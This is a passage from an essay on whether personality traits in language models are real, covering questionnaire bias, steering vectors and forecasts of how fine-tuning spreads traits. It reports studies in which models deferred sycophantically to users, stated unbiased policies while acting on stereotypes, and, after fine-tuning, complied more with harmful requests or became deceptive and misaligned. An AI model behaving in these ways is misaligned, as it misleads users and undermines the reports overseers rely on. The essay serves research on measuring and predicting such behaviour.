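For sycophancy the link vanished, and the rates of deferring show why. The models switched to the user's view 55 percent of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation, 43 percent of the time after items about deferring, and almost never after items about independent judgment. The Big Five questionnaire cut the rate to 17 percent, even though it doesn't mention dilemmas or deferring to users. An auditor who measured sycophancy after giving a questionnaire would therefore report far less of it than users would encounter.

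These figures don't show whether the models were following their own answers or the wording of the questions. An engineer could test this by keeping the questions in the prompt and replacing the answers with their opposites.

The link between honesty answers and behavior mostly held when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, which makes a common cause more plausible for honesty. But the link was concentrated in a few models. Three had correlations between .86 and .97 across conversations, while seven of the others were at .15 or below. The two policies in the honesty items, matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable, also aren't opposites, and Kocielnik and colleagues treat the honesty case as provisional. With the tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between answers and behavior across conversations.

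For implicit bias, the link between questionnaire answers and behavior was just as strong without the questionnaire in the prompt, but it ran opposite to the expected direction. The models endorsed sorting words without bias and then sorted them by stereotype. The data for this task fall into two clumps, one for each policy in the questionnaire. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the mismatch between what models endorse and what they do, and is little evidence of whether stronger endorsement goes with stronger bias. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changed what the models say about bias more than it changed their associations. Training would then be a common cause of the answers and the sorting, but that cause could not be described as a lack of bias.

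The failure of the Big Five in this experiment is less informative than it looks. When a model answered the questionnaire in two conversations with the same settings, the variations in its agreeableness score across settings correlated at only .07. Nearly all of that variation was therefore noise, which can't predict behavior. *The Personality Illusion* varied similar settings and may have the same problem. Giving each model 30 different personas was a better test because it made the model's openness scores much more repeatable (.61), but the scores still did not reliably predict its behavior.

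Models with higher neuroticism scores turned over fewer cards, a behavior that the questionnaire's items about worrying or feeling blue don't mention. This was the one result across models of the kind a trait explanation needs. But it came from one of eight pairings of a trait with a task, only 11 models were tested, and the questionnaire was in the prompt when they played. In another pairing, models with higher openness scores showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

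### Why a reliable score need not measure a trait

The questionnaires in these studies passed the usual quality checks. Psychologists commonly report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers to a scale's items correlate. Its standardized form is the Spearman-Brown formula with items in place of situations, so ten items with a mean correlation of .50 give an alpha of .91. For people, an alpha above .70 is usually considered acceptable. All five of Contreras's factors reached at least .93, and the models' scores barely changed between sets of runs.

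Alpha measures reliability. It can't establish validity, meaning that the scale measures the trait it is named after, because alpha is calculated only from answers to the scale. If each model in a group answered consistently across ten rewordings of "I am kind", alpha would be high even if none of the models treated anyone kindly.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, identified one thing other than a trait that makes answers go together. Some models favor one end of the scale whatever the item asks. To detect this, a questionnaire needs both forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool", where agreement counts against the trait. The researchers model an answer *x* as

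*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *e*

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the level of the trait, *b* is the bias toward one end and *e* is noise. Here *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. If *F* and *R* are a model's average raw answers to the two kinds of item, then apart from noise

*F* = *θ* + *b* and *R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Solving for the trait and the bias gives

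*θ* = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2 and *b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5. Then *F* and *R* are both 4, the trait estimate is 3, the midpoint of the scale, and the bias is 1. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would score the model 4 and call it anxious, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items would score it 6 − 4, or 2, and call it calm.

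Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. People who agree with neuroticism items such as worrying tend to disagree with reversed items such as keeping their cool, so their average answers to the two kinds of item correlated at −.82. Among models the correlation was +.68. The share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias, meaning a tendency to give similar answers whatever the items say, is (1 + *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is this correlation. That is 9 percent for the people and 84 percent for the models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 percent of those between models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item.

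The researchers then looked at 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. Among models, the average correlation between a scale's items depended almost entirely on its share of reverse-keyed items, falling as that share rose toward half (*r* = −.95, against −.41 in people). Scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of .85 to .96, which most psychologists would read as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, alpha fell to around zero or below.

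Behavioral tasks had the same fault. A model choosing between lotteries may prefer whichever is labeled B, and it will seem risk-seeking if B is always the risky option. The boldness tests involving a drone, patients and investments may also have this fault.

Most of the 56 models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, which included recent Claude and GPT models, were on average about half as biased as the open ones but still more biased than the average person. The percentages also describe differences between models, so if training had made every model equally agreeable, agreeableness would contribute nothing to them. But after the correction for bias, most models scored near the middle of each scale, and a strong shared trait would have put them nearer one end.

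Correcting for this bias wouldn't show that the rest of the score measures a trait. A model that had learned to describe itself as kind could endorse the kind items and reject the unkind ones whether or not it treated users kindly, and the formula of Meyer and colleagues would count those answers as trait. Contreras found another sign that the answers depend on the form of the question. The questionnaire also had 60 items that described a situation and had the model choose a response. The models' rankings on these items and on the rating items were unrelated (mean correlation −.07), even when the items concerned the same tendency.

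### Items that come close to the behavior

The behavior-specific items predicted behavior within one conversation, but they closely resembled the task. They asked whether the model intended to use independent judgment or defer to the user on moral dilemmas, and the task measured whether it deferred. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity gave those items an advantage over the Big Five, and say this was intentional because they wanted to know whether specific items predict better. That is a sensible way to look for good predictors, but as an explanation, "it deferred because it intended to defer" is hardly better than the empty drives that Maze warned about.

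Explaining a model's deference by its stated intention to defer isn't completely circular, because the statement and the deferring are separate outputs, and the statement can turn out to be wrong. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of mismatch in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They took 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded each as a claim about the advice a model gives. From these they made 2,262 situations in which a user asks what to do, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. The 25 models' ratings of the statements poorly predicted their advice. For example, many models endorsed thinking before acting but often recommended the impulsive option.

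A failure like that is informative because the items were so close to the behavior. If the models' advice had matched their ratings, the researchers would have learned that the models describe their own advice accurately, which is worth knowing, but not why they give it. When the items are distant from the behavior, a successful prediction is more informative than a failed one. It would be unsurprising if a question about forgiving people failed to predict whether a model approves a wrong sum. If it did predict this in a separate conversation, the engineer would have a reason to look for something that the forgiving answers and the approvals have in common.

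To run that test, the engineer could write forty questionnaire items about trusting people, forgiving them and avoiding quarrels, with half reverse-keyed and none about facts or figures. A, B and as many other models as possible would answer each item in a new conversation. The engineer would then measure how often each model approved wrong figures in conversations without the questionnaire, and compare those rates with the questionnaire scores across models.

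Kocielnik and colleagues have the closest result so far, although the models in that comparison had the questionnaire in the prompt. Among their 11 models, those with higher agreeableness scores switched to the user's view slightly less often, with a standardized slope of −.27. The confidence interval runs from −.92 to +.38, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, moderately positive or absent.

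## Testing for an internal state identified apart from the behavior

A questionnaire score is another output of model A, even when it predicts A's other outputs. Psychologists have struggled to find better evidence inside people's brains, but a language model's internal states are easy to measure. An engineer who has A's weights can record A's activations while it answers the user with the budget, change some of them, and have A answer again. If the engineer can identify a pattern in the activations without relying on A's approvals of wrong figures, and that pattern makes A go along with users, then citing it to explain an approval isn't circular.

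### Finding a trait direction

The most common method compares the activations behind two sets of replies. Researchers instruct a model to answer a list of questions agreeably, then to answer the same questions disagreeably. At one layer, they average the activations over each set and subtract:

*v* = mean of *h* on high-trait text − mean of *h* on low-trait text

Here *h* is the activation at that layer, averaged over a reply's tokens, and *v* is the trait direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied this formula to 53 traits in two models.

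Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on agreeable replies and (2, 6) on disagreeable ones. Then *v*, the first average minus the second, is (3, −4), with length 5. To measure how far a new activation lies along *v*, the engineer multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in *v*, adds the products and divides by the length of *v*. An activation of (4, 1) gives (12 − 4)/5, or 1.6, and one of (1, 5) gives (3 − 20)/5, or −3.4. Steering the model by adding half of *v* turns (4, 1) into (5.5, −1). The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

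A sparse autoencoder finds directions without trait labels. It is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of many thousands. Since only a few features are active on any one token, a researcher can often guess what a feature responds to by reading the text on which it is active. One feature might respond to recipes and another to apologies. To look for agreeableness, the researcher checks which features are active on agreeable text and inactive on disagreeable text.

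### How the circle can return

Suppose the engineer finds a direction in A, names it "agreeableness", and says that A approved 398 because this direction was active. The trait label may already have shaped the direction at every stage. Researchers produce the high-trait text by telling a model to show the trait, and a judge often removes the replies that don't show it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) kept only replies that another model had scored high enough for both the trait and coherence. Researchers may then pick the layer, strength or feature that makes the model's replies look most agreeable. By that point, "the agreeableness direction makes the model agreeable" is true because of how they chose the direction.

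A cause can legitimately be identified by its effect. In the early 1800s Friedrich Sertürner isolated morphine from opium partly by testing which extract put dogs to sleep. But once he had isolated it, chemists could weigh it, analyze it and give it to someone else. Several checks can similarly show that a trait direction is more than a label for the tests used to find it.

- Test the direction on prompts that played no part in finding it. It might otherwise reflect the topics of the original questions.
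- Rewrite the high-trait and low-trait text in different words. A direction that tracks the word "gently" should then lose its connection with the trait.
- Steer both ways. Adding the direction should raise the trait and subtracting it should lower it, whereas mere damage to the model might have the same effect either way.
- Count incoherent replies. A model that can no longer answer hasn't become more neurotic.
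- Steer with random directions of the same length. If they also change how often the model agrees, part of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all.
- Measure activity along the direction when nobody is steering. It should be higher in ordinary conversations where the model goes along with the user than in those where it doesn't.

Measuring behavior separately from tone also helps, because a steered model might write more warmly about generosity and still keep the money. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) records a judge's rating of each reply, the activity along the trait direction, and the choice the model makes, such as how many dollars it shares.

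### Steering in new situations

Zhang and colleagues carried out several of these checks on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each Big Five trait, they collected 500 pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair began with the same situation, such as someone needing reassurance after a break-up, but one ended with a high-trait reaction and the other with a low-trait reaction. They kept a feature as a candidate if it was active on at least 80 more sentences in one set, high-trait or low-trait, than in the other, and on at least a fifth of the sentences in one set.

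They then steered the model with each candidate at several strengths while it answered six open questions about how it would behave. A language model, followed by a psychologist, judged whether the answers were coherent and moved clearly between the two ends of the trait. The rule for passing was lenient, since a candidate needed a positive judgment on only one of the six questions. If a useless candidate had a 5 percent chance of passing each question, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − .95⁶, or about 26 percent. The language model's judgments were also lenient. When Zhang and colleagues compared it with three psychologists on 723 candidates, the psychologists rejected 183 of the 286 it accepted.

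A lenient selection rule does little harm if the final test uses new material, because a feature that passed selection by luck should fail the test. For this test, Zhang and colleagues used TRAIT, a benchmark in which a user describes a situation and the model must recommend one of several actions. The table shows the share of the model's valid replies that recommended a high-trait action.

| Trait | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
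|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .628 | .705 | .785 |
| Conscientiousness | .829 | .870 | .904 |
| Extraversion | .397 | .446 | .661 |
| Neuroticism | .102 | .212 | .441 |
| Openness | .516 | .521 | .544 |

Agreeableness moved by about 8 percentage points each way. Openness barely moved, so there is little reason to call its feature an openness feature. At least 94 percent of replies stayed valid in every condition. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with random features, but random disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the results in the table. If steering had pushed each score up or down at random, all five traits would have come out in the right order about once in 1,000 tries. This assumes that the six questions had already determined each feature's direction.

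The researchers also tried difference-of-means directions, and the results show why it is worth steering both ways and counting invalid replies. The extraversion direction lowered extraversion whether they added or subtracted it. Adding the neuroticism direction raised the neuroticism score to .929, but only 14 percent of the replies were valid. In one invalid reply, the model repeated more than twenty times that it was stuck in this situation. For agreeableness, though, this simpler method worked better than the sparse autoencoder, moving the score to .807 and .422 with 99 percent of replies valid.

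When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the sentences, the agreeableness feature was active on 224 of the 500 high-trait sentences and 64 of the low-trait ones, close to the 202 and 45 for the original wording. It appears to track warmth, since it was strongest on words such as "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", but it was inactive on more than half of the agreeable sentences. A model can correct a sum warmly, so an engineer could not assume that this feature has anything to do with approving 398.

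The conscientiousness feature probably responds to the meaning of the whole clause before the full stop, rather than to the full stop itself. Its activity peaked on the full stop in 346 of the 347 high-trait sentences where it was active, but it was active on only 31 of the low-trait sentences, which also end in full stops.

### Whether the human pattern was a prediction

Zhang and colleagues next steered the same features while the model took SocialEval, a test of interpersonal abilities. They found that the gains and losses in performance matched research on people. Agreeableness, for example, helped with managing anger but hurt performance on organizational tasks. They state no advance predictions and compare the results with the human literature afterward. If they had written down their predictions before the test, the match would be strong evidence that the features represent the traits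 they are named after.

With more than a dozen abilities per trait and a large literature to draw on, a reader can find some precedent for most results. Steering toward neuroticism raised the score for social warmth from .500 to .561, and the paper suggests this happened because replies became more emotionally expressive. If the score had fallen, irritability would have explained the drop equally well. Steering toward extraversion lowered the scores for conversational skill from .586 to .544 and for teamwork from .611 to .569, which few psychologists would have predicted.

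The benefits of agreeableness are also smaller than they sound. The model scored .515 on managing anger both without steering and when steered toward agreeableness, and .294 when steered away from it. The scores for organizational skill are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test had eleven questions. If so, the drop from .545 to .455 is a difference of one question.

A better version of this test would predict in advance which abilities agreeableness should improve, worsen or leave alone, and then compare those predictions with the results. It would also have to allow for spillover, since steering one trait often changes others. In *PERSONA* (2026), a direction for nervousness raised a model's nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4.

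### Forecasting traits from training data

Chen, Arditi and colleagues tried a more demanding use of trait directions in *Persona Vectors* (July 2025). A persona vector is a difference-of-means direction that an automated procedure builds from a written description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far training moved a model along one of these vectors and how much the model then showed the trait. Chen and colleagues also proposed using the vectors to screen training data. Before training, the developer runs the data through the model, measures how far the activations lie along a vector such as the one for evil, and sets aside any dataset that scores high.

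Such a forecast can't be circular in the way the engineer's remark about the budget was, because the developer makes the measurement before the behavior exists. The forecast can also be wrong, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested it on training data that looked harmless. They trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts the model already believed. For each fact, they generated two kinds of data. One came from a model instructed to assert the false claim and never admit it was false, and the other came from a model that had read a coherent story in which the claim was true.

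The copies trained on the plain assertions gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 facts. Yet the two kinds of data scored about the same on all eight persona vectors tested, including the one for evil. Both scored higher than matched true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors distinguished false data from true but did not predict which false version would cause more misalignment. A different internal measurement tracked misalignment much better. Among copies trained on plain assertions, misalignment correlated at .96 with how strongly the trained model still represented the true fact as true.

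This result limits the method but doesn't refute it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on datasets of increasingly wrong answers to mathematics problems, and misaligned answers rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent. The data also scored higher on the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, so a developer could have used the vectors to rank those datasets. Persona vectors may give reasonable warning of a large change in character but be a poor guide to smaller ones. A developer who sees a high score for dishonesty still can't be sure whether it reflects a trait the model will acquire or only the falsehood of the text.

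### Whether a direction is a describable cause

Boag asked for a cause that one can describe without mentioning its effects. The agreeableness feature that Zhang and colleagues found, number 525 at layer 9, is a direction that can be written as a list of numbers without using the word "agree". This description meets Boag's demand, but so would any other list of numbers. It is harder to establish whether this particular list identifies the cause.

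Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering can't settle this. For small changes, they approximate the effect of steering as

*o* ≈ *o*₀ + *αJv*

where *o* is the model's set of scores for possible next tokens, *o*₀ is the same set without steering, and *α* is the steering strength. *J* is a matrix that says how each small change in the activations alters the scores. If some other direction *w* has no effect on the scores, so that *Jw* = 0, then *J*(*v* + *w*) = *Jv*. Adding *w* to the trait direction changes the list of numbers and leaves the output the same. There are infinitely many such combinations, so an engineer who looks only at outputs can't say which of them is the model's agreeableness.

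They tested this in two small models by adding random perpendicular directions to the trait directions for agreeableness and four other traits. The trait ratings changed by about an eighth of a standard deviation on average. This is a weak test because most random directions have little effect. They also found each trait direction by two methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two agreeableness directions pointed about 110 degrees apart, but the ratings they produced differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. This result is more striking, although two directions can also produce similar ratings because neither has much effect. The argument is also limited because *J* changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect in one conversation may have one in another.

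Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions from early copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Many of the early directions could still steer the finished assistant.

Saying that this direction is A's agreeableness is therefore an overstatement. The claim that A's agreeableness involves activity that this direction partly captures is easier to defend. Recording A's activations without steering it can narrow the choice of direction further. If two directions steer A equally well but A's activations vary along only one of them in ordinary conversations, the other can't explain why A sometimes approves wrong figures and sometimes doesn't.

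Even a well-identified direction may not justify the trait word. Boag raised a similar objection to Eysenck's theory of extraversion. An engineer who knew that activity along a certain direction made A approve wrong figures could explain the approvals by that activity, without the word "agreeable". The word would be useful only if the same activity also led A to praise bad poems and abandon correct answers.

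### Whether the state normally produces the behavior

A direction that makes A agree when an engineer adds it may play no part when A ordinarily agrees, just as opium can put Laura to sleep without explaining why she falls asleep on an ordinary night.

A model can also have such a direction without having the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a direction for evil after 0.22 percent of OLMo-3's pretraining, and early directions of this kind still steered the later assistant, which isn't normally evil. A model that can write a villain's lines presumably needs some internal means of doing so. Model B may well contain a direction for agreeableness and still correct nearly every wrong figure. If A is more agreeable than B, users' messages would have to activate the direction more readily in A, or the direction would have to affect A's replies more.

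Steering tends to have its largest effects on traits that a model doesn't normally show. Zeng and colleagues called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10. In both of their models, all nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, were natural. The biggest gains were in traits such as exaggeration, making up facts and sycophancy. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since a model that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points. Still, dramatic steering demonstrations often involve behavior the model seldom produces by itself. To learn whether a direction sustains a natural trait, researchers would have to subtract that direction, but Zeng and colleagues only tested adding directions.

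An intervention can also produce the expected behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that many interventions push activations outside their normal range, where they may trigger computations that the model otherwise never uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured this effect by planting pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. They then trained directions to switch the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, between 81 and 100 percent of the successful switches on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted pathway. A researcher who didn't know about the pathway would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model chooses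 pronouns.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on activity outside the normal range. That is reassuring for difference-of-means directions, which researchers don't train to produce a particular answer, but somewhat less so for a feature picked from hundreds by its effect. The check for abnormal activity also caught no more than 2.6 percent of the misleading successes when each unit in a planted pathway stayed within its own normal range. These tests covered grammar and pronouns, so they don't show how often trait directions work by an unnatural route.

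Some researchers check that steering keeps the activations close to normal. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steered activations stayed within 10 percent of their usual length and pointed in almost the same direction, which rules out crude damage. But on the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that switches made through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to normal activations than switches made through the genuine one, so a small intervention doesn't necessarily work through the pathway the model normally uses.

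Conversely, activity along a direction can be a good sign of a trait but have little influence on what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues found a feature that was active on 88 percent of conscientious sentences and 10 percent of unconscientious ones, yet steering with it hardly changed the model's answers. Across 50 behaviors in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the gap between the activations on the two kinds of text explained only 0.2 percent of the variation in how well steering worked.

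In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then fitted directions that predicted the characters' scores from the model's activations. The directions cleanly separated adjectives at opposite ends of each trait, and steering with the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose to describe itself. But that steering had no visible effect when the prompt included a description of a character, and steering had little effect on open-ended answers. A direction like this would poorly explain a chatbot's ordinary replies, which are open-ended and usually follow hidden instructions.

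The internal state should also be measured before the model replies, because a cause must come before its effect. Researchers often average activations over the whole reply, but activations late in a reply depend partly on the agreeable words the model has already written, so high activity there could be a result of having agreed. To avoid this, an engineer can record A's activity at the last token of the user's message and compare the conversations in which A goes on to approve 398 with those in which it corrects the figure.

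If activity along the direction is higher before approvals than before corrections, the engineer can hold it at its level before corrections, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the budget prompt a hundred times. Suppose approvals drop from eighty to twenty, while A can still multiply and holding random directions at a fixed level makes no difference. That would be good evidence that the activity normally helps produce the approvals. If A still approves eighty times, the direction may be able to make a model agree, but it isn't why A approves 398.

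## Testing whether the trait predicts more than simpler forecasts do

Holding A's activity at a fixed level requires access to its weights, which most chatbot users don't have. But anyone can write down a prediction based on A's agreeableness and then check whether A behaves that way. McCrae and Costa relied on predictions like these to defend trait explanations. However, many of the correct ones don't support that defense, because someone who had never heard of the trait could have made them too.

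### What counts as surplus

A trait attribution has predictive surplus if it meets two conditions:

1. It correctly forecasts behavior that played no part in making the attribution.
2. Adding it to a forecast that mentions no trait makes that forecast more accurate.

An engineer who called model A agreeable because it approved wrong sums and accepted false dates can test that description by seeing how A responds to bad poems, but not by giving it more sums or dates. The engineer should write down the forecast before running the test.

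The second condition is harder to meet. Imagine that the average model praises 60 percent of bad poems and A praises 62 percent. The engineer predicted that A would often praise bad poems, and it did, but anyone who knew the average would have predicted the same. A forecast based on ability is harder to improve on. Weak models may fail to notice both that a sum is wrong and that a poem is bad, so A's score on an arithmetic test might predict its praise as well as its agreeableness does.

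### More of the same behavior

Counting A's past approvals is enough to forecast that A will approve the next wrong figure, so the trait adds nothing to that forecast.

This is still true if the topic changes and the behavior stays the same, even though such forecasts can be very accurate. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied this by fine-tuning five models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, specialized set of examples. Some of their examples were flattering answers to legal or medical questions, and others were unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often each model flattered users or gave unsafe advice on other topics, and found that the two rates roughly followed a line:

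Φ⁻¹(*p*_new) = *α* + *β* Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained)

Here *p*_trained is the rate of the behavior on the topic used in training, and *p*_new is the rate on another topic. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. *α* and *β* are the line's intercept and slope.

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically accounted for 94 percent of the variation in flattery on new topics and 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice. For flattery, a model's rate was about the same across topics, so a model that flattered 70 percent of users with legal questions would flatter about 70 percent of those with financial questions.

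These results are good evidence that the behavior generalizes across topics. But a person could make the financial forecast by copying the legal rate, without any opinion about the model's character. The term "sycophantic" would add predictive value only if it predicted a different behavior, or predicted the financial rate better than the legal rate does.

### Training for one trait and measuring the others

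Trait accounts can meet that requirement by predicting spillover, the change in other traits when someone trains or prompts a model to show one. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured it for 24 traits, including agreeableness, cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and a taste for risk. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the pretrained version of the same model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They had four ways of inducing a trait:

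- a system prompt telling the model to show it
- eight example replies in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example replies
- reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when a judge scored its replies high for the trait

Not every method suited every model, which left 240 combinations of trait, method and model. After each run, a language model scored replies to at least 100 test questions for every trait. The researchers excluded 24 runs that barely changed their target trait. These included fine-tuning for agreeableness in two of the three models, so the study provides little evidence about what that training would do.

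They then compared several forecasts of the spillover from fine-tuning. To build the forecast from human psychology, they matched each trait to its nearest human equivalent, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of how those traits correlate in people, and had it fill in a table of predictions. For example, honest and humble people tend not to be narcissistic, so training for honesty and humility should lower narcissism.

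The "drift" forecast ignores which trait the training was for. To predict how training for cooperation changes narcissism, it uses the average change in narcissism after training the same model for each of the other traits. The table gives each forecast's rank correlation with the observed spillover, which measures how well the forecast ordered the changes from largest fall to largest rise.

| Forecast | Rank correlation |
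|---|---|
| The model's own prediction of how it would change | .24 |
| Correlations between traits in people | .32 |
| Changes after fine-tuning aimed at no trait | .34 |
| Claude's prediction with no theory to follow | about .35 |
| Average drift, whatever the target | .58 |
| Changes after prompting the same model to show the trait | .58 |
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | .71 |

Predictions based on human psychology were much better than chance, and better still, at .41, for the pairs of traits that correlate most strongly in people. But some of those pairs, such as narcissism and power-seeking, overlap in meaning, so predicting one from the other is close to predicting more of the same behavior. Hunter and colleagues removed test questions that measured two traits at once, but they acknowledge that some of what they call spillover is this kind of overlap.

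Claude made forecasts from eight theories, including human psychology and the idea that training changes a model's persona, and none clearly beat the forecasts it made without a theory. However, Claude may have thought about human personality when making those forecasts too, even though nobody told it to.

The .71 is better treated as a rough ceiling than as a competing forecast. If traits caused the spillover, different models should show similar spillover, so the agreement between them doesn't count against a trait account. It doesn't count much in favor of one either, because all three models learned from the same examples and two of them are versions of the same model. Hunter and colleagues say human psychology captures about half of the predictable signal, since its correlation of .32 is about half the .69 at which models agree with one another. In terms of variance, the share is only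 about a fifth (.32² divided by .69²).

### What the trait forecast adds to drift

Drift is the more serious rival explanation. Most kinds of fine-tuning made Qwen3.5-9B claim more often to be sentient, comply with more harmful requests and show less care for the user. This drift closely matched the difference between the model and its pretrained version (*ρ* = .88), so fine-tuning for almost anything seems to undo some of the training that made the model an assistant. This explanation doesn't depend on which trait the fine-tuning targeted.

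Drift's higher correlation doesn't mean that the human-trait forecast is useless. A forecast that scores .32 can improve one that scores .58 if it is right about different things. Partial correlation measures this. It is the correlation between the trait forecast and the outcome after removing from both whatever the drift forecast accounts for:

*r* = (.32 − .58*o*) / √((1 − .58²)(1 − *o*²))

Here the overlap, *o*, is the correlation between the two forecasts. If *o* is .2, the numerator is .204, the denominator is .798, and the partial correlation is about .26. If *o* is .5, the numerator is .030, the denominator is .705, and the partial correlation is about .04.

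| Assumed overlap | Partial correlation of the trait forecast | Correlation of the two forecasts combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .39 | .66 |
| .2 | .26 | .62 |
| .35 | .15 | .59 |
| .5 | .04 | .58 |

These overlaps are assumptions. Hunter and colleagues report how well each forecast matched the outcome, but not how well the two forecasts matched each other. They have released their data, so anyone could calculate this. Until someone does, we can't tell from the study whether human trait correlations add useful predictive information beyond drift or almost none.

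There is some reason to expect a low overlap, because the drift forecast for narcissism is nearly the same whatever the training targeted, whereas the human forecast is positive for some targets and negative for others. If that keeps the overlap near .2, the trait forecast adds useful information. It also requires no fine-tuning, while the drift forecast requires running the experiment on many other traits first.

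### Where the human pattern failed

The forecast based on human data failed most clearly for cooperation. More cooperative people tend to be more agreeable, but when Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models to be cooperative, agreeableness and care for the user each fell by .52 on average, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Compliance with harmful requests rose by .84 and punitiveness by .62. Across all the traits affected by cooperation training, the forecast correlated at −.44 with the observed changes.

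Drift may account for much of this. In Qwen3.5-9B, training raised compliance with harmful requests by .56 and lowered care for the user by .99, on average across targets. The cooperation figures are averages over three models, so they aren't strictly comparable, but training for cooperation may have reduced care for the user no more than training for other targets did. Isolating the effect of cooperation training requires subtracting the drift.

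Other failures are harder to explain by drift. Spillover between two traits often depends on which one is trained, and a table of human correlations cannot predict this, however accurate it is, because a correlation is the same in both directions. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by .59, almost exactly as predicted. Training for narcissism should have lowered honesty and humility by about as much, but the drop was only .08.

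Hunter and colleagues also looked for a structure in the models' own behavior. They treated each prompted or trained version of a model as if it were one person taking a personality test, and applied factor analysis to 19 of the traits. The same three factors appeared in all three models:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking, with sycophancy alongside them
- agreeableness and care for the user, against punitiveness and spitefulness
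- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics

The factors matched across models at .92 or higher on a scale where 1 is perfect, whereas shuffled data rarely exceeded .58. The researchers had already subtracted the average spillover for each method, so the factors are not simply drift. The factors also group cooperation with honesty rather than with agreeableness, which fits the failed forecast. A forecast based on them might therefore improve on simpler forecasts by more than one based on human traits does. Testing this would require deriving the factors from some models, using them to predict spillover in others, and comparing those predictions with a forecast based on drift alone.

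### A forecast that allows for drift

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whether fine-tuning will produce each of 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy. To account for drift, it counts a misbehavior as having emerged only if fine-tuning increases it more than harmless fine-tuning does in the same model. As with persona vectors, the developer gets the forecast before training the model, but here a language model reads the training data and rates how strongly the data pushes toward each misbehavior.

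A simple statistical model combined these ratings with two facts that can be known without looking at the data: how often each failure had emerged in earlier experiments, and how often the language model already showed it. Chen and colleagues fitted the statistical model on 12 weaker language models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. Given one case in which a failure emerged and one in which it didn't, it assigned the first a higher probability 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Leading language models that predicted from a sample of the data scored between 48 and 65 percent.

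The most useful rating was the highest one a dataset received for any failure. Once the forecast included this, a high rating for the particular failure being predicted slightly lowered the predicted risk. So knowing how corrupting the data was in general helped predict deception more than knowing how deceptive it was. We would expect this if training on bad data gives a model a broadly bad character.

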